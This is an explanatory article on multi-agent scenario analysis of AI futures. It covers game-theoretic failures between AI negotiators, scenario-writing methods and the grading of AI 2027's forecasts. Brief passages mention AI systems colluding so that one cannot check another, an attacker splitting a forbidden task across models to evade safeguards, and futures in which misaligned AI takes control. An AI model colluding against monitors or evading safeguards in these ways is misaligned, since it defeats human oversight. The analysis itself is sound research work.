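# Multi-agent scenario analysis for AI futures: how cooperation between AI systems and people could fail or succeed

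## What does it mean to analyse a future with many AI systems and many people?

Multi-agent scenario analysis is the study of what could happen when many AI systems, companies, governments and ordinary people interact, each with its own aims. It draws on game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose), economics and AI safety research. Practitioners write accounts of possible futures, build mathematical models, role-play companies and governments, and simulate interactions between AI systems. Most AI safety work has focused on one AI system and the person or company behind it, whereas multi-agent analysis focuses on interactions between such systems, where much can go wrong even if each system works as intended.

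An invented case shows how a deal that would benefit both sides can fail. Maria wants a new kitchen, Tom is a joiner with a free month, and each has an AI assistant to negotiate for them. Tom gains from any price above £5,000. Maria can pay at most £6,000, but Tom's assistant can't know that. Based on similar customers, it estimates a 60 per cent chance that she would pay £10,000 and a 40 per cent chance that she would stop at £6,000. There is time for only one offer. Asking £6,000 would earn Tom £1,000 for certain. Asking £10,000 would earn him £5,000 six times in ten, or £3,000 on average, so the assistant asks £10,000. Maria's assistant rightly refuses, and there is no deal. At £5,500, each of them would have been £500 better off.

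Neither assistant made a mistake. Maria's assistant could have disclosed her limit, but a customer with £10,000 to spend would gain by claiming the same limit, so Tom's assistant had little reason to believe it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem. An agent that does not know what the other side will accept has to weigh better terms against the risk of a refusal, and sometimes it asks for too much and loses the deal. Because the cause is incentives rather than a lack of skill, the report warns that general progress in AI may not solve the problem.

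Alignment is the match between an AI system's goals and the intentions of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Tom's assistant was aligned with Tom, and Maria's with Maria. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls the relation between a person and that person's AI system a "vertical" coordination problem, and the relation between several principals with their own preferences a "horizontal" one. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one. Here it even made agreement harder, since an assistant less devoted to Tom's profit might have asked for £6,000 and closed the deal. Alignment still matters, because Maria would hardly be safer with an assistant that ignored her budget.

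Real AI agents have rarely lost deals like this so far. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 contract negotiations between large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), in which the buyer knew the likely demand for the goods and the seller did not. The agents reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of them. But agreement took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers, and the extra haggling consumed 21 to 34 per cent of the possible joint gain, given the delay costs that the experimenters assumed. The least capable models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the most capable models never did.

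It is unclear whether the high rate of agreement is due to the agreeable manners of present chatbots. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), LLMs accepted most offers, while Bayesian agents, programs that calculate the most profitable move from probabilities, often refused. This suggests that agents that bargain harder might lose more deals. But the most capable models that Liang and Xu tested bargained longest and still secured the largest share of the possible gain (before any deduction for delay).

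### Scenarios, forecasts, models and simulations

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as an AI system, a person, a company or a state. Tom is an agent and also the principal of another agent, his assistant. Hammond and colleagues mostly use the word for the more autonomous and goal-directed AI systems, and admit that the line is unclear. A future is multipolar if several actors or AI systems hold comparable power, rather than a single company, state or system being far ahead of the rest.

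A scenario is a detailed, internally consistent account of one way the future could go. The writer doesn't claim it is the most likely one. For example, a scenario might describe a town where every household and tradesman bargains through an AI assistant, explain how the assistants learn to bluff, and follow the consequences for people who need a roof mended in a hurry. Writing such an account forces the writer to explain how each step leads to the next. If nobody can explain why the tradesmen keep using assistants that lose them work, the scenario has a gap, and readers may learn more from that gap than from the rest of the scenario.

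A scenario differs from a forecast, though readers easily confuse them. A forecast attaches a probability to a stated event by a stated date, for example a 30 per cent chance that half of all building contracts in a country pass through AI negotiators by 2030. We can later check the forecaster's probabilities against what happened. Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid and easier to reason about, but can only lower the probability that the whole account comes true.

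In a formal model, the analyst states assumptions as mathematics and derives what follows from them. The conclusions are certain given the assumptions, but no more reliable than the assumptions themselves. The comparison of £3,000 with £1,000 was a very small formal model. In a simulation, the analyst sets up agents and rules, runs them and records what they do, as Liang and Xu did with buyers and sellers. A simulation can produce behaviour that nobody thought to assume, but it is hard to tell whether that behaviour is only a product of the set-up. In practice, analysts combine all of these methods, and a written scenario often rests on a model for one step and a forecast for another.

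### Two games

Game theorists describe a situation by listing what each party can do and giving each party a payoff for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that represents how much the party values the result, whether or not its reasons are financial or selfish. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party gains by changing only its own. Behaviour tends to settle at an equilibrium, though the result may not be good.

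The Stag Hunt is a coordination game. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can go after hares alone. These are the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use, with the row player's first in each pair:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Both hunters do best if both hunt stag, and neither would then want to switch. But both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to stag alone drops from 0 to −1.2. The better choice depends on what a hunter expects the other to do. If he thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1.2), or 2.2*p* − 1.2, which beats the safe 0 only when *p* is above about 0.55. Two hunters who each put *p* at one half will hunt hare, although each would prefer that both hunt stag. Talking helps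 here, because a hunter who says he will hunt stag, and expects to be believed, does best by hunting it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma talk does much less. Hammond and colleagues mention an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Give two diners such assistants, let each assistant either book one table or book everywhere, and put in the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues give for the dilemma:

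| | Other books one table | Other books everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Book one table** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Book everywhere** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If the other assistant books one table, an assistant gets its diner 1.5 points by booking everywhere and 1 by booking one table. If the other books everywhere, it gets its diner 0 by doing the same and −0.5 by booking one table. Booking everywhere is half a point better in both cases, so both assistants do it and each diner gets 0, although each would have got 1 if both assistants had booked one table. Promising to book only one table doesn't change this, because the assistant that hears the promise still gains by booking everywhere.

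A binding commitment would change the result, with one side undertaking to hold back if, and only if, the other does. A signed contract can provide this, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) is an early attempt to have LLM agents negotiate and draw up such contracts for themselves. Repetition can also change the result. Suppose that after each evening there is a probability *q* that the same two assistants meet again, and that each responds to a single betrayal by booking everywhere from then on. Holding back earns 1 + *q* + *q*² + …, or 1/(1 − *q*), while a betrayal earns 1.5 once and nothing after. Holding back is therefore at least as good as betrayal when *q* is one third or more. This threshold is low, but it assumes that the assistants can recognise each other when they meet again, and booking everywhere forever also remains an equilibrium.

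The dilemma, like Maria and Tom's situation, is mixed-motive, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash. Both players in the dilemma prefer 1 each to 0 each, but each would like to be the only one who overbooks. Chess is pure conflict, since one player's gain is the other's loss, which leaves no room for cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues point out that pure conflict is unusual. There are 144 distinct two-player games with two choices each, counting only how the players rank the outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. With a third player, some pair nearly always has a reason to work together. These counts don't show how often each type of game occurs in life, but Dafoe and colleagues think pure conflict is fairly rare there too. AI researchers nevertheless achieved many of their best-known successes at chess, Go and two-player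 poker, which are all games of pure conflict.

### Three kinds of failure and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by two questions: do the agents have the same goals, and do people want them to cooperate?

| Failure | Agents' goals | What people want of the agents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Cooperation | Two cars each swerve to avoid a crash, and swerve into each other |
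| Conflict | Partly shared, partly opposed | Cooperation | Fishing companies' agents empty a lake they all depend on |
| Collusion | Usually partly opposed, sometimes the same | Competition, or checks on one another | Sellers' pricing software settles on high prices at the customers' expense |

Strictly defined, miscoordination requires identical preferences over every outcome. Two people almost never have these, but AI systems can, because one principal can give a team of agents the same goal. The Stag Hunt falls just outside this definition because a lone stag hunter loses 1.2 while the other hunter loses nothing, but the report also uses the term for situations where common interest dominates.

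"Conflict" has a much broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. It covers any outcome of a mixed-motive situation that could be improved for one party without harming another. Economists call the set of outcomes that can't be improved this way the Pareto frontier, so conflict is any outcome short of it. War counts, and so does Maria's kitchen, where nobody raised their voice. The broad definition is useful because it shows that a lost bargain and a war can have the same structure, with private information or broken trust behind both. But the term doesn't indicate how bad an outcome is, so counting "conflicts" between AI agents without weighting them by severity reveals very little.

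Collusion is a problem of agents cooperating too well, whereas the usual worry is that they fail to cooperate. Agents can collude without intending to. For example, software that adjusts prices by trial and error may find that high prices are profitable when its rivals keep theirs high. Collusion also matters to AI safety researchers because several of their methods use one AI system to check or criticise another, and the check is of little use if the two work together.

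This classification also helps predict which problems will fade as AI systems improve. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease, because agents can avoid it by communicating better and modelling each other more accurately. They don't predict this for the other two problems, where the agents' goals are at odds with the result people want and more capable agents may do more harm in pursuing them.

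Seven risk factors, on their account, can bring such failures about:

- Information asymmetries: the owner of a sound used car cannot prove that it is sound, so the buyer walks away.
- Network effects: thousands of assistants run on the same underlying model, and one flaw in it appears in all of them at once.
- Selection pressures: developers keep the agents that outdo their rivals, and aggressive agents spread.
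- Destabilising dynamics: in 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook.
- Commitment and trust: a criminal who can guarantee to restore stolen files once the victim pays will find more victims willing to pay.
- Emergent agency: one tool plans research, another predicts how molecules behave, a third makes chemicals, and together they could design a dangerous compound that none of them could design alone.
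- Multi-agent security: an attacker splits a forbidden task between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one with few.

The list is not meant to be complete, and the entries overlap. For example, a dispute can start from private information, escalate because each side's software reacts to the other's, and drag on because neither side can make a promise the other believes.

The report deliberately excludes the alignment of individual AI systems, along with any danger that a single system could pose in much the same way. It also deliberately leaves out most discussion of benefits, such as AI help with human cooperation, systems that keep working when one part fails, and a wider spread of the gains from AI. The taxonomy is therefore a list of things to look for, and cannot settle whether a world with many AI agents is better or worse than a world with few. *New Report*, the Cooperative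 AI Foundation's February 2025 announcement of the report, put most of these dynamics in the future. Agents have spread since then, and by July 2026 Liang and Xu could describe Walmart as already using them to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

### Who deals with whom, and what would count as success

It matters which kinds of agent are dealing with each other. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish cooperation between people (perhaps with AI as a tool, such as a translation program), between people and AI systems, between AI systems, and between teams that each consist of a person and an AI system. Maria and Tom belong to the last group. As AI improves, Dafoe and colleagues expect the AI systems in such teams to do more of the cooperating, as two fully self-driving cars would while their passengers read.

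Results from one mix of AI systems and people may not hold in another. AI systems can exchange far more information than people can, and faster, sometimes in a code that people find hard to read. Self-driving cars that did well among other automated vehicles had trouble with human drivers, who assert themselves in small ways such as inching forward at a junction. An experiment with only AI agents therefore provides little evidence, on its own, about a market in which half the traders are people.

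Success also depends on whose perspective we take. Maria wants a good price. The operator of a marketplace, or a government, wants good deals to go through across the whole population, and may care little who gets the better end of any one deal. Dafoe and colleagues call these the individual and the planner perspective. They treat cooperation as a joint gain where something worse was possible. A definition of success has to start there, but it needs more, because a cartel also meets that test. Under a fuller standard, cooperation succeeds if the parties gain, outsiders are not harmed, and people can still change course afterwards.

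This standard does not specify how the parties should divide the gain. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, Claude models traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees. A stronger model sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and a weaker one sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Both people may well have been better off at either price. Participants with the weaker model got worse terms on average and did not seem to notice. The standard also needs a starting point for measuring the gain. A victim who pays a ransom to recover files is better off than one who loses them, but nobody would call that cooperation, so the gain has to be measured from where things stood before the threat.

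Keeping people able to change course can conflict with the gains from cooperation. Hammond and colleagues observe that some commitments are believable only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to hand them to machines. Keeping a person formally in charge may not be enough. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defence system targeted a British aircraft. The system's operators had one minute to overrule it, but they trusted it, and both men on the aircraft died.

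## How is a scenario written, and how have written scenarios fared?

Scenario writing as a planning method began with Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist who worked in the 1950s at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Kahn studied nuclear war, which had few past cases to learn from and no way to run experiments. He wrote step-by-step accounts of how a crisis might turn into a war and called them "scenarios", a word he took from the film business. Each step had to follow from a decision a government might really make, so a reader could see where a different decision would have prevented the war.

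Around 1970 planners at the oil company Shell, among them Pierre Wack, brought the method into business. They described futures in which oil-exporting states used their growing power to raise prices, while most of the industry expected oil to stay cheap. Oil prices roughly quadrupled after October 1973, and Shell is said to have reacted faster than its rivals, though much of that story comes from Shell's own planners. Managers had never written down their assumption that oil would stay cheap, because nobody doubted it. Wack cared more about making them notice that assumption than about picking the right future.

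AI researchers have borrowed from both traditions. When the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, designed a set of AI scenarios in 2024 and 2025, it drew on a RAND study of new military technologies, Shell's latest energy scenarios and the pathways that climate scientists use. It also drew on a story about AI that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021.

### From a question to a list of variables

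Writing a scenario starts with a question narrow enough to answer. "In 2032, could people still overrule the AI systems that run hospitals, ports and banks?" is a better question than "What will AI do to society?" because a writer can tell which facts are relevant.

Next the writer lists the actors, their goals and the information each one has. In a scenario about AI, the actors would include AI developers, governments, the organisations that buy AI systems, and the systems themselves. A developer knows how its own system did in safety tests but sees only what its rivals choose to publish, and a hospital that buys the system may have seen no results at all. If the list leaves out what information each actor has, the writer can too easily produce a story in which everyone reacts sensibly to dangers that only the writer can see.

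The writer then chooses variables that are both uncertain and important to the answer. CFG began with 25 candidates and kept nine. It dropped candidates that affect the answer mostly through another candidate. A public backlash, for instance, matters largely because it makes a treaty more likely. CFG also dropped candidates that mostly follow from the others, such as job losses, which depend on how capable AI agents become. An analyst who kept these candidates would count the same uncertainty twice.

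### Twenty-four futures from four variables

Morphological analysis means listing every combination of the variables' values and then removing those that can't occur. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed it in the 1940s. For the question about 2032, four variables will do:

| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Leading developers | One; several |
| Leading AI systems that are aligned | All; some; none |
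| Agreement on AI development that the parties can verify | Yes; no |
| Important decisions | Held by people; delegated to AI systems |

That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, some of which would probably not have occurred to anyone who started from a favourite story. In one, for example, every AI system is aligned and none disobeys anyone, but people have delegated all the important decisions and it is unclear whether they could take them back.

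If there is one leading developer and it has a single system, that system is either aligned or not, so "some aligned" is impossible. Striking out the four combinations that pair one leading developer with "some aligned" leaves 20. But a leading company might run one model for its own research and another for customers, with different training and different faults. An analyst who takes this view puts the four combinations back. They include a future in which a company uses an aligned system to monitor a misaligned one, which many safety researchers would want to study.

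Other judgements are just as open to dispute. Someone might say that an agreement needs at least two leading developers, and strike out "one leader" with "agreement". Someone else would keep it, since a leader could make an agreement with a government, or with rivals who are behind and want a say. Or an analyst might argue that people can't hold on to important decisions if none of the leading systems is aligned. The set shrinks quickly as these judgements accumulate:

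| Judgements applied | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| A single leader has a single system | 20 |
| The above, and an agreement needs two leading developers | 16 |
| Both of the above, and people can't keep control if no system is aligned | 13 |

The last judgement looks like a mistake. A future with misaligned systems and people still in charge may be unstable, but it isn't a contradiction, and it can last for years. Safety measures could still make a difference during those years, so deleting such scenarios would remove the futures in which a reader has most to decide. It seems safer to delete only contradictions and label everything else as unlikely.

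### Writing one future forward

A combination is a list of conditions, and the story has to explain how they come about. One combination has several developers, some aligned systems, no agreement and delegated decisions. In a story that leads to it, two developers sell systems that schedule operations in hospitals. One spends six months on safety tests and the other three weeks. The faster developer reaches the market first, and its system requires staff approval less often, which managers like because approvals take up nurses' time. The more careful developer loses customers and cuts its own tests to two months. By the third year, most hospitals have handed scheduling over to these systems, and few staff could draw up a schedule by hand.

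A critic can now ask why the careful developer didn't publicise its rival's poor test results. The writer might reply that the developer may never have seen them, but then the critic can ask why no insurer requested them before covering the hospitals. If the writer has no answer, the story rests on an assumption about insurers that isn't among the four variables, and the writer has to defend that assumption or add a variable.

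Finally, the writer names early signs, which are events that should come sooner or more often in this future than in others. Rising AI revenue is a poor sign because it occurs in nearly every future. Hospitals dropping the rule that a person must approve the schedule is a better one. If an analyst thinks hospitals have a 60 per cent chance of dropping the rule by 2028 in this scenario and a 20 per cent chance in a rival scenario, seeing it happen by then should triple the odds of this scenario against the rival.

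### The Centre for Future Generations: 512 combinations and five stories

CFG's nine variables all had yes-or-no values, which gives 512 combinations. CFG lists four rules for discarding combinations, which together leave 210. One rule excludes futures with powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download) but no large-scale misuse. CFG said it excluded these because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because the combination was unlikely. Another rule excludes failed alignment in futures without automated AI research, because CFG thought alignment less pressing there.

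Another rule excludes scenarios in which the United States and China start an arms race without automated AI research. CFG reasoned that AI would probably not become a national security priority without the rapid gains such research would bring. This is doubtful, because governments can race over a mistaken belief about the other side, as the United States did in the late 1950s over a "missile gap" that turned out not to exist. CFG's own definition of the rivalry requires only that both governments launch big projects to outpace each other.

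The remaining rule contains a slip. It excludes scenarios that combine a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement. CFG defines "narrow" as less than a year in its list of variables, but as at least a year in its explanation of the rule. Under the list's definition, the combination is impossible if the front-runner is American, because a front-runner is by definition a year ahead of everyone else, but it is possible if the front-runner is Chinese. The rule therefore removes the futures in which a Chinese developer leads the world by a year and no agreement is in force, which CFG doesn't mention in its explanation. Outsiders can find this slip only because CFG published its rules, which few scenario writers do.

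CFG used its judgement to narrow the 210 combinations to about ten scenarios, so as not to overwhelm readers. It grouped combinations that seemed alike and took comments from 20 experts, none of them directly affiliated with industry. CFG's *The future of AI* presents the result as five stories, each with two endings. The stories are arranged by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates or several compete.

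In "Plateau", for instance, AI progress slows because developers run short of good training data. In 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, bets on one last giant training run. In one ending the run disappoints, investors flee and society gets time to adapt to cheap, useful AI. In the other it succeeds, and a rival releases a comparable model that anyone can download. A research group removes the safeguards within months, and automated hacking overwhelms small firms and town governments. The endings are easy to compare because they split on the result of a single training run. But what people do with the result matters just as much, and a reader could imagine a successful run followed by better security.

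The first draft of the arms race story assumed that escalating competition would lead to acute conflict. Some expert reviewers thought the two sides might instead settle into a long, tense rivalry without fighting, so CFG wrote both endings. Game theorists would call this a disagreement about which equilibrium the parties reach. A writer may not notice that they have assumed one equilibrium until someone else reads the story.

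CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to test their plans against every scenario rather than rely on one. Without likelihoods, nobody can say how well the set has done. In "Plateau", progress stalls further in late 2026, but METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly. CFG never claimed that a plateau was likely, so this mismatch isn't evidence for or against its method.

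### Kilian and colleagues: 15 million combinations and a survey

CFG's team made most of the judgements itself. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) used a survey instead in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. They described the future of AI with 14 variables, such as the speed of progress, the state of competition and the strength of international governance, each with three or four possible values. The paper counts 47 values, but its results table lists 46, which produce the 15,116,544 combinations it reports.

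Nobody can read 15 million combinations. Analysts therefore compare values in pairs, asking of each pair whether the two could hold together, and a single "no" removes every combination that contains the pair. With 46 values spread over 14 variables there are only 981 pairs to check. (The small example above has 30 pairs, more than its 24 combinations, so there the shortcut saves nothing.)

The survey asked people to rate how likely each value was and how severe its effects on security and stability would be. Kilian and colleagues received 79 sets of answers about likelihood and 42 about impact. The respondents, who rated their own expertise, included people at AI companies, risk analysts and members of online AI alignment forums. The group was small and self-selected, and respondents with only basic knowledge gave widely scattered answers.

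Respondents rated an AI arms race 86 out of 100 for impact and 67 for likelihood. They rated international cooperation 13 for impact, meaning they saw it as harmless, and 37 for likelihood. They thought advanced AI was much more likely to be held by several actors (66) than by a single centralised one (38). They rated a very fast leap in capability as the most severe possibility (88) but gave it a likelihood of only 45. A typical respondent therefore expected something like the multipolar futures that this kind of analysis deals with, and thought they would be competitive.

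These likelihoods are ratings, not probabilities, although they sometimes appear as percentages in the paper. The four possible states of competition score 37, 49, 63 and 67, which adds up to 216, because respondents rated each state separately. Kilian and colleagues then scored each pair of values by averaging its two ratings. When the ratings differ, this makes the pair look more likely than the less likely of its two values. For example, several actors holding advanced AI (66) together with a very fast leap (45) scores 55.5, but if these were probabilities, the chance of both could not be more than 45%.

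A computer program then sorted the pairs into clusters with similar scores, as raw material for written scenarios. The analyst chooses the number of clusters. The survey spreads the judgements over more people and makes them easier to inspect, but someone still has to decide how many futures there are and what distinguishes them.

### AI 2027: one story with dates

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, takes the opposite approach and tells one story in great detail. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents that speed up AI research, and races against American rivals and a Chinese company called DeepCent. During 2027, OpenBrain's systems first automate all coding and then reach superintelligence, meaning they are far better than people at practically every intellectual task. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown"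 ending.

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, rather than from a grid of combinations. When the first draft reached an ending, its writers threw it away and started again. They relied on trends, expert comments and wargames, in which people play the parts of companies and governments. They wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. Unlike CFG, they said they were aiming for predictive accuracy.

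People took such a story seriously partly because of Kokotajlo's earlier one, *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, the earlier scenario got nearly everything right apart from some dates and a predicted wave of AI propaganda that never came. For example, it put American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. This record is impressive, but it is only one scenario, and people remember it because it did well. A fair test would also include the forgotten scenarios from 2021.

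### How its authors graded it

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the story with events. For each measurable prediction they estimated a pace: 1 means that reality moved as fast as the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. They concluded that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on track. Some of the items:

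| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (a coding test), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65 per cent depends on how the graders averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave between 58 and 66 per cent. A plain average of all 15 would have given 75 per cent, and the median was 84 per cent. The graders had a good reason to average by category, even though it lowered their own scenario's score.

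The result also depends on which curve counts as the prediction. METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that task length was growing at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the curve in the team's originally published graph. But that graph contained an error. Compared with a typical curve from the model the graph was meant to show, task length was growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace, slightly ahead of the scenario.

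Dividing the scenario's elapsed time by the relative pace of real events gives new dates. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become about 32 and end in December 2027, while the 33 months to the end of 2027 become about 51 and end in mid-2029. The rise to superintelligence that the scenario puts in 2027 would therefore take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. The graders moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. The calculation assumes that the world is following the same scenario at a different speed, and the new dates mean very little if it is not.

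The most disputed item was uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. It scored 17 per cent, far below the rest, and pulled the average down. In an exchange at Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, one of the graders explained that the score was so low mainly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting level, not the rate of growth. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also said in a reply that the team had overestimated uplift at the start, before a METR study found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. It is hard to settle whether the low score reflects slow progress or a bad measurement in 2025.

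### The later revisions

By August the grade had risen from 65 per cent. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put reality at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace. At 75 per cent, an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers would arrive in mid-2027. But they had also changed the method by removing old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores with their poor result on SWE-bench Verified, and by grading public and internal uplift separately. There are sensible reasons to grade a forecast on its recent items, but readers can't treat the whole rise as a sign that AI sped up.

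A much larger revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused around 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if these figures are right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect an AI system that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down.

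This compares one quantity at one company with the story, so it doesn't replace the August grade. It is still striking, because a closely related quantity had the worst score of all in February. The speed-up may have grown very quickly in 2026, or nobody could measure it well, or both. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the published report leaves out some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He agrees about the direction, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of such a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half.

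The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the use of tests like METR's to measure AI progress. These tests favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real research is messier. Using internal figures from OpenAI and Google, he argues that AI systems manage far shorter tasks at work than the tests suggest. He also argues that the length of real-world tasks that OpenAI's systems complete successfully 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* had predicted. His evidence is of little use for judging Anthropic, which had not released comparable data, so the two camps are partly describing different companies.

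More gradings will follow, but the measurements behind them are becoming less reliable. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns in the rest of its title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Some critics have also published predictions of their own. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027, but METR's estimate, if it holds up, already counts against that.

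*AI 2027* did fairly well on trends such as revenue and task length, and worse on how people and governments would respond to them. American companies stayed much closer together than it predicted. In its account of mid-2026, the Chinese government starts to take AI seriously and combines its companies' work into one national project, which Lifland and colleagues say has not happened. Their largest error was in predicting how important the public would consider AI, although they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure this. The scenario was about right on China's lag, which it put at six months against a measured seven. These are only a few items, but they suggest that extending a trend is easier than predicting how several parties will respond to it.

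Some of the story can't be graded yet. In the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, one reader points out that nobody can grade the claim that a model "was aligned" until something goes wrong. The two endings depend largely on that claim.

### Does detail mislead?

The main objection to detailed scenarios is that adding detail makes a story seem more likely while making it less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although the two events together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone. The invasion provided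 a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

But adding steps to a story makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of the whole story is about 11 per cent. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, accepts this. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, he says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working things out in detail is valuable even when the particular story is unlikely.

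There is good evidence that detail exposes hidden assumptions. Because they had a draft to read, reviewers noticed that CFG's arms race always ended in acute conflict. The graders of *AI 2027* could trace one poor score to a wrong estimate of uplift in early 2025 because the scenario gave a number. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes another example, an older forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra was close on the spending and hardware that would go into AI, but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year, when the true figure was nearer 200. A forecaster who had said only that AI would take a few decades could have been just as wrong without anyone learning why.

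But all these benefits went to people who examined the work closely, and most readers of a story don't. For example, when Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027*, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians (the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived) were somewhat later. Even a careful reader could have missed this difference, because a story has to put each event on one date. The median can be later than the most likely year because AI might arrive decades after that year but not decades before it. In November 2025 they added a note to clarify this, "to prevent misunderstandings".

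Detail also does little to help test assumptions that every version of a story shares. The two endings of *AI 2027* start from roughly the same premises, so comparing them can't show whether those premises are sound. That takes a story that starts from different premises, such as CFG's "Plateau" or the AI Futures Project's January 2026 scenario about several superhuman AIs competing for control.

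Supporters of this objection sometimes forget that a general outcome can be much more likely than any one story that illustrates it, because there may be many other ways to get there. If there were 20 routes by which people could lose control of AI, no two of which could happen together, and each had a 1.5 per cent chance, the total would be 30 per cent. Showing that one route is improbable would hardly change that total. Equally, a gripping account of one route is no reason to raise it, unless the account reveals a route that nobody had counted.

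A writer can avoid the worst of this by giving probabilities for the few steps the conclusion depends on, and by showing where the contributors disagree. *AI 2027* did this in its supporting research but not in the story. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025) helped forecast when AI would surpass the best human programmers, and expected it to take about three times as long as the other contributors did. The story gives a single date, so only readers of the supporting research can take that disagreement into account.

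## When would rival AI developers slow down together?

Scenario writers have to guess how rivals will respond to one another, and *AI 2027* was less accurate in these guesses than on trends. Formal race models focus on these responses and leave out nearly everything else. The best-known early model of an AI race has a gloomy result, partly because developers in it cannot slow down in response to one another.

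### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

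A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

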